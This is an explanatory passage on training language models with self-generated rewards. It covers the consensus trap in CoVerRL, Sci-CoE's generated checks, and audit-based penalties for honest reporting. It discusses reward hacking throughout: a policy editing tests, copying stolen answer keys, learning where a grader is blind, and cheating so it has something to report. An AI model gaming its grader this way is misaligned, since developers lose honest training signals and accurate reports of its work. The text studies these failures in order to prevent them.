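*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the second outcome the consensus trap. A wrong majority does limited damage at first. Suppose ten attempts produce two copies of one wrong answer, one correct answer and seven other wrong answers. The vote rewards the two copies and gives the correct answer nothing, but it is right to give the other seven nothing, so 70% of the rewards are right. Training then makes the majority answer more common. Once nine of the ten attempts give the same wrong answer, at most 10% of the rewards are right, and few other answers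 remain to reveal the mistake. When Pan, Yan and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems this way, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%.

Their remedy is to train the model as a verifier too. The model answers each question 32 times, then checks up to eight solutions that reach the majority answer. A question stays in the training data only if most of these checks approve the solution. The verifier earns a reward for approving the majority answer and for rejecting the least common one. With this method, over 90% of rewards stayed correct, and the share of correct majority labels rose from 75% to 88%. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks, after the model had a chance to check and revise its answer.

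| Model | Before training | Majority vote | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 27.1% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 22.0% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.5% | 41.1% | 45.8% |

The verifier's payoff doesn't depend on the correct answer, yet the verifier learns to catch some wrong majority answers. This works because most majority answers were right to begin with. The verifier learns what the reasoning behind them usually looks like, and can then flag those whose reasoning looks different. If majority answers in some subject were mostly wrong, the same training would lead it to approve errors.

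Verification improved, but by less than it first appears. The largest model's accuracy at judging its own solutions to one set of problems rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. By then, 76.8% of its first attempts were correct, so a verifier that approved everything would have scored about 77%. The smallest model's verifier came to reject nearly half of the incorrect solutions it checked, up from 22%, while rejecting about 5% of the correct ones. Balancing correct and incorrect examples also seems to matter. In a variant without that balance, which also used a different update method, the verifier learned to reject almost everything, and the policy's accuracy collapsed.

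In *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one model writes solutions to science questions and also writes checks to test them, such as repeating a calculation in reverse. A fixed outside model with 235 billion parameters carries out the checks. Training begins on labelled questions and then moves to unlabelled ones, where a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes. He and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement alone favours trivial checks, such as whether an answer has the right format, because every solution passes them. So they also reward checks that differ from each other without straying too far from the average. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-parameter model.

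| Training | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| No labels, agreement only | 58.1% | 63.0% |
| 400 labelled questions | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| 4,000 labelled questions, agreement only | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| 4,000 labelled questions, varied checks | 64.1% | 63.5% |

Without labels, training made the model slightly worse. However, GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain in the third row is a single question. The differences on the much larger MMLU-Pro are also small. With more unlabelled questions, the full method reached 65.7% and 64.3%.

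The reward for varied checks doesn't depend on which solutions are correct, so it can prevent trivial agreement but doesn't identify those solutions. The labels and the outside model help identify them. The GPQA-Diamond score fell to 59.6% when the trained model carried out its own checks. It fell to 58.1% when the model was trained on the outside model's direct verdicts, without written checks, so the outside model wasn't enough on its own.

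### Endless attempts and few labels

Making the grader as capable as the policy may not keep the contest even, because the two learn from different sources. The policy can get unlimited information about the grader by producing more responses and having them scored. The grader's information about what people want is limited to its labels and pretraining, and it can't reliably label any new test cases it generates.

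Suppose developers collect 10,000 labels to train the grader, and each step of policy training scores 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. After ten steps, the policy has received 10,240 scores, more than the grader has labels. The grader may learn more from a label than the policy learns from a score, because the grader can generalise from it. But the number of scores keeps growing, and training steers the policy towards the cases where the grader generalises badly.

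### Paying for predictions of an audit

A few expensive audits can be more useful if both players have to predict the results. After finishing a task, the policy would list any shortcuts it took, with evidence, and give a probability that an audit would confirm the list. The grader would separately report any reward hacking it found and give a probability of its own. Auditors would then check a random sample of cases, including some where neither player reported a problem. Each player's penalty would be the squared difference between its probability and the audit result, as in the appeals described earlier.

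This penalty is lowest on average when a player gives its honest estimate. If audits confirm a certain kind of claim 70% of the time, an estimate of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of 50% and 0.30 for an estimate of 100%. Auditors choose cases unpredictably, so even rare audits give the players an incentive to estimate every case carefully.

The players could also predict each other's reports. If the policy admits to a hack and predicts that the grader will miss it, developers learn about a blind spot. But rewarding these predictions has the same weakness as other rewards for agreement. If both players always report that nothing is wrong and predict that the other will too, neither is penalised for its predictions. Only the audits penalise this strategy. If 10% of responses contain a hack, a grader that is certain every response is clean has an average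 penalty of 0.1 on the audited cases, while one that recognises every hack has none.

Training the policy this way has risks. If the reward for reporting also affects how the policy performs the task, the policy may learn to cheat so that it has something to report. Learning to predict what the grader will miss could also teach the policy where to cheat, since both use the same weights.

### What pretrained models already know

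The first of two replies to this pessimism about information is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a grader can get by with less knowledge than the policy. Multiplying two primes to check a factorisation is much easier than finding them. But easy checking saves computation, and the grader still needs to know what to check for. Checking is also not always easy for a language model. Before CoVerRL training, the seven-billion-parameter model solved 25.5% of a set of competition problems and correctly judged only 30.9% of its own solutions, whereas rejecting every solution would have been right about three times in four.

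The other reply is that pretrained models already contain much information about what people want, which is a strong point against the practical importance of the swap argument. A current language model can distinguish solving a programming problem from editing the tests or copying a stolen answer key. If training still rewards such behaviour, the developers have failed to get the available information into the payoff. Using a pretrained model to check for obvious cheating could prevent many hacks without new labels.

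The reply doesn't refute the argument, because pretraining is one of the places where outside information can enter. But it shows that little additional information may be needed. Suppose developers know that a grader either judges correctly 80% of the time or has its labels reversed, and they consider the two equally likely. Five trusted labels are then enough to tell which is true with 94% confidence.

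Five labels would not expose a grader that judges by length. If 90% of long responses are good and 90% of short ones are bad, this grader agrees with 90% of randomly chosen labels, more than the honest grader does. Developers would have to label long, bad responses to discover the problem. A policy trained on this grader would soon produce many of them, but the grader would still rate them as good.
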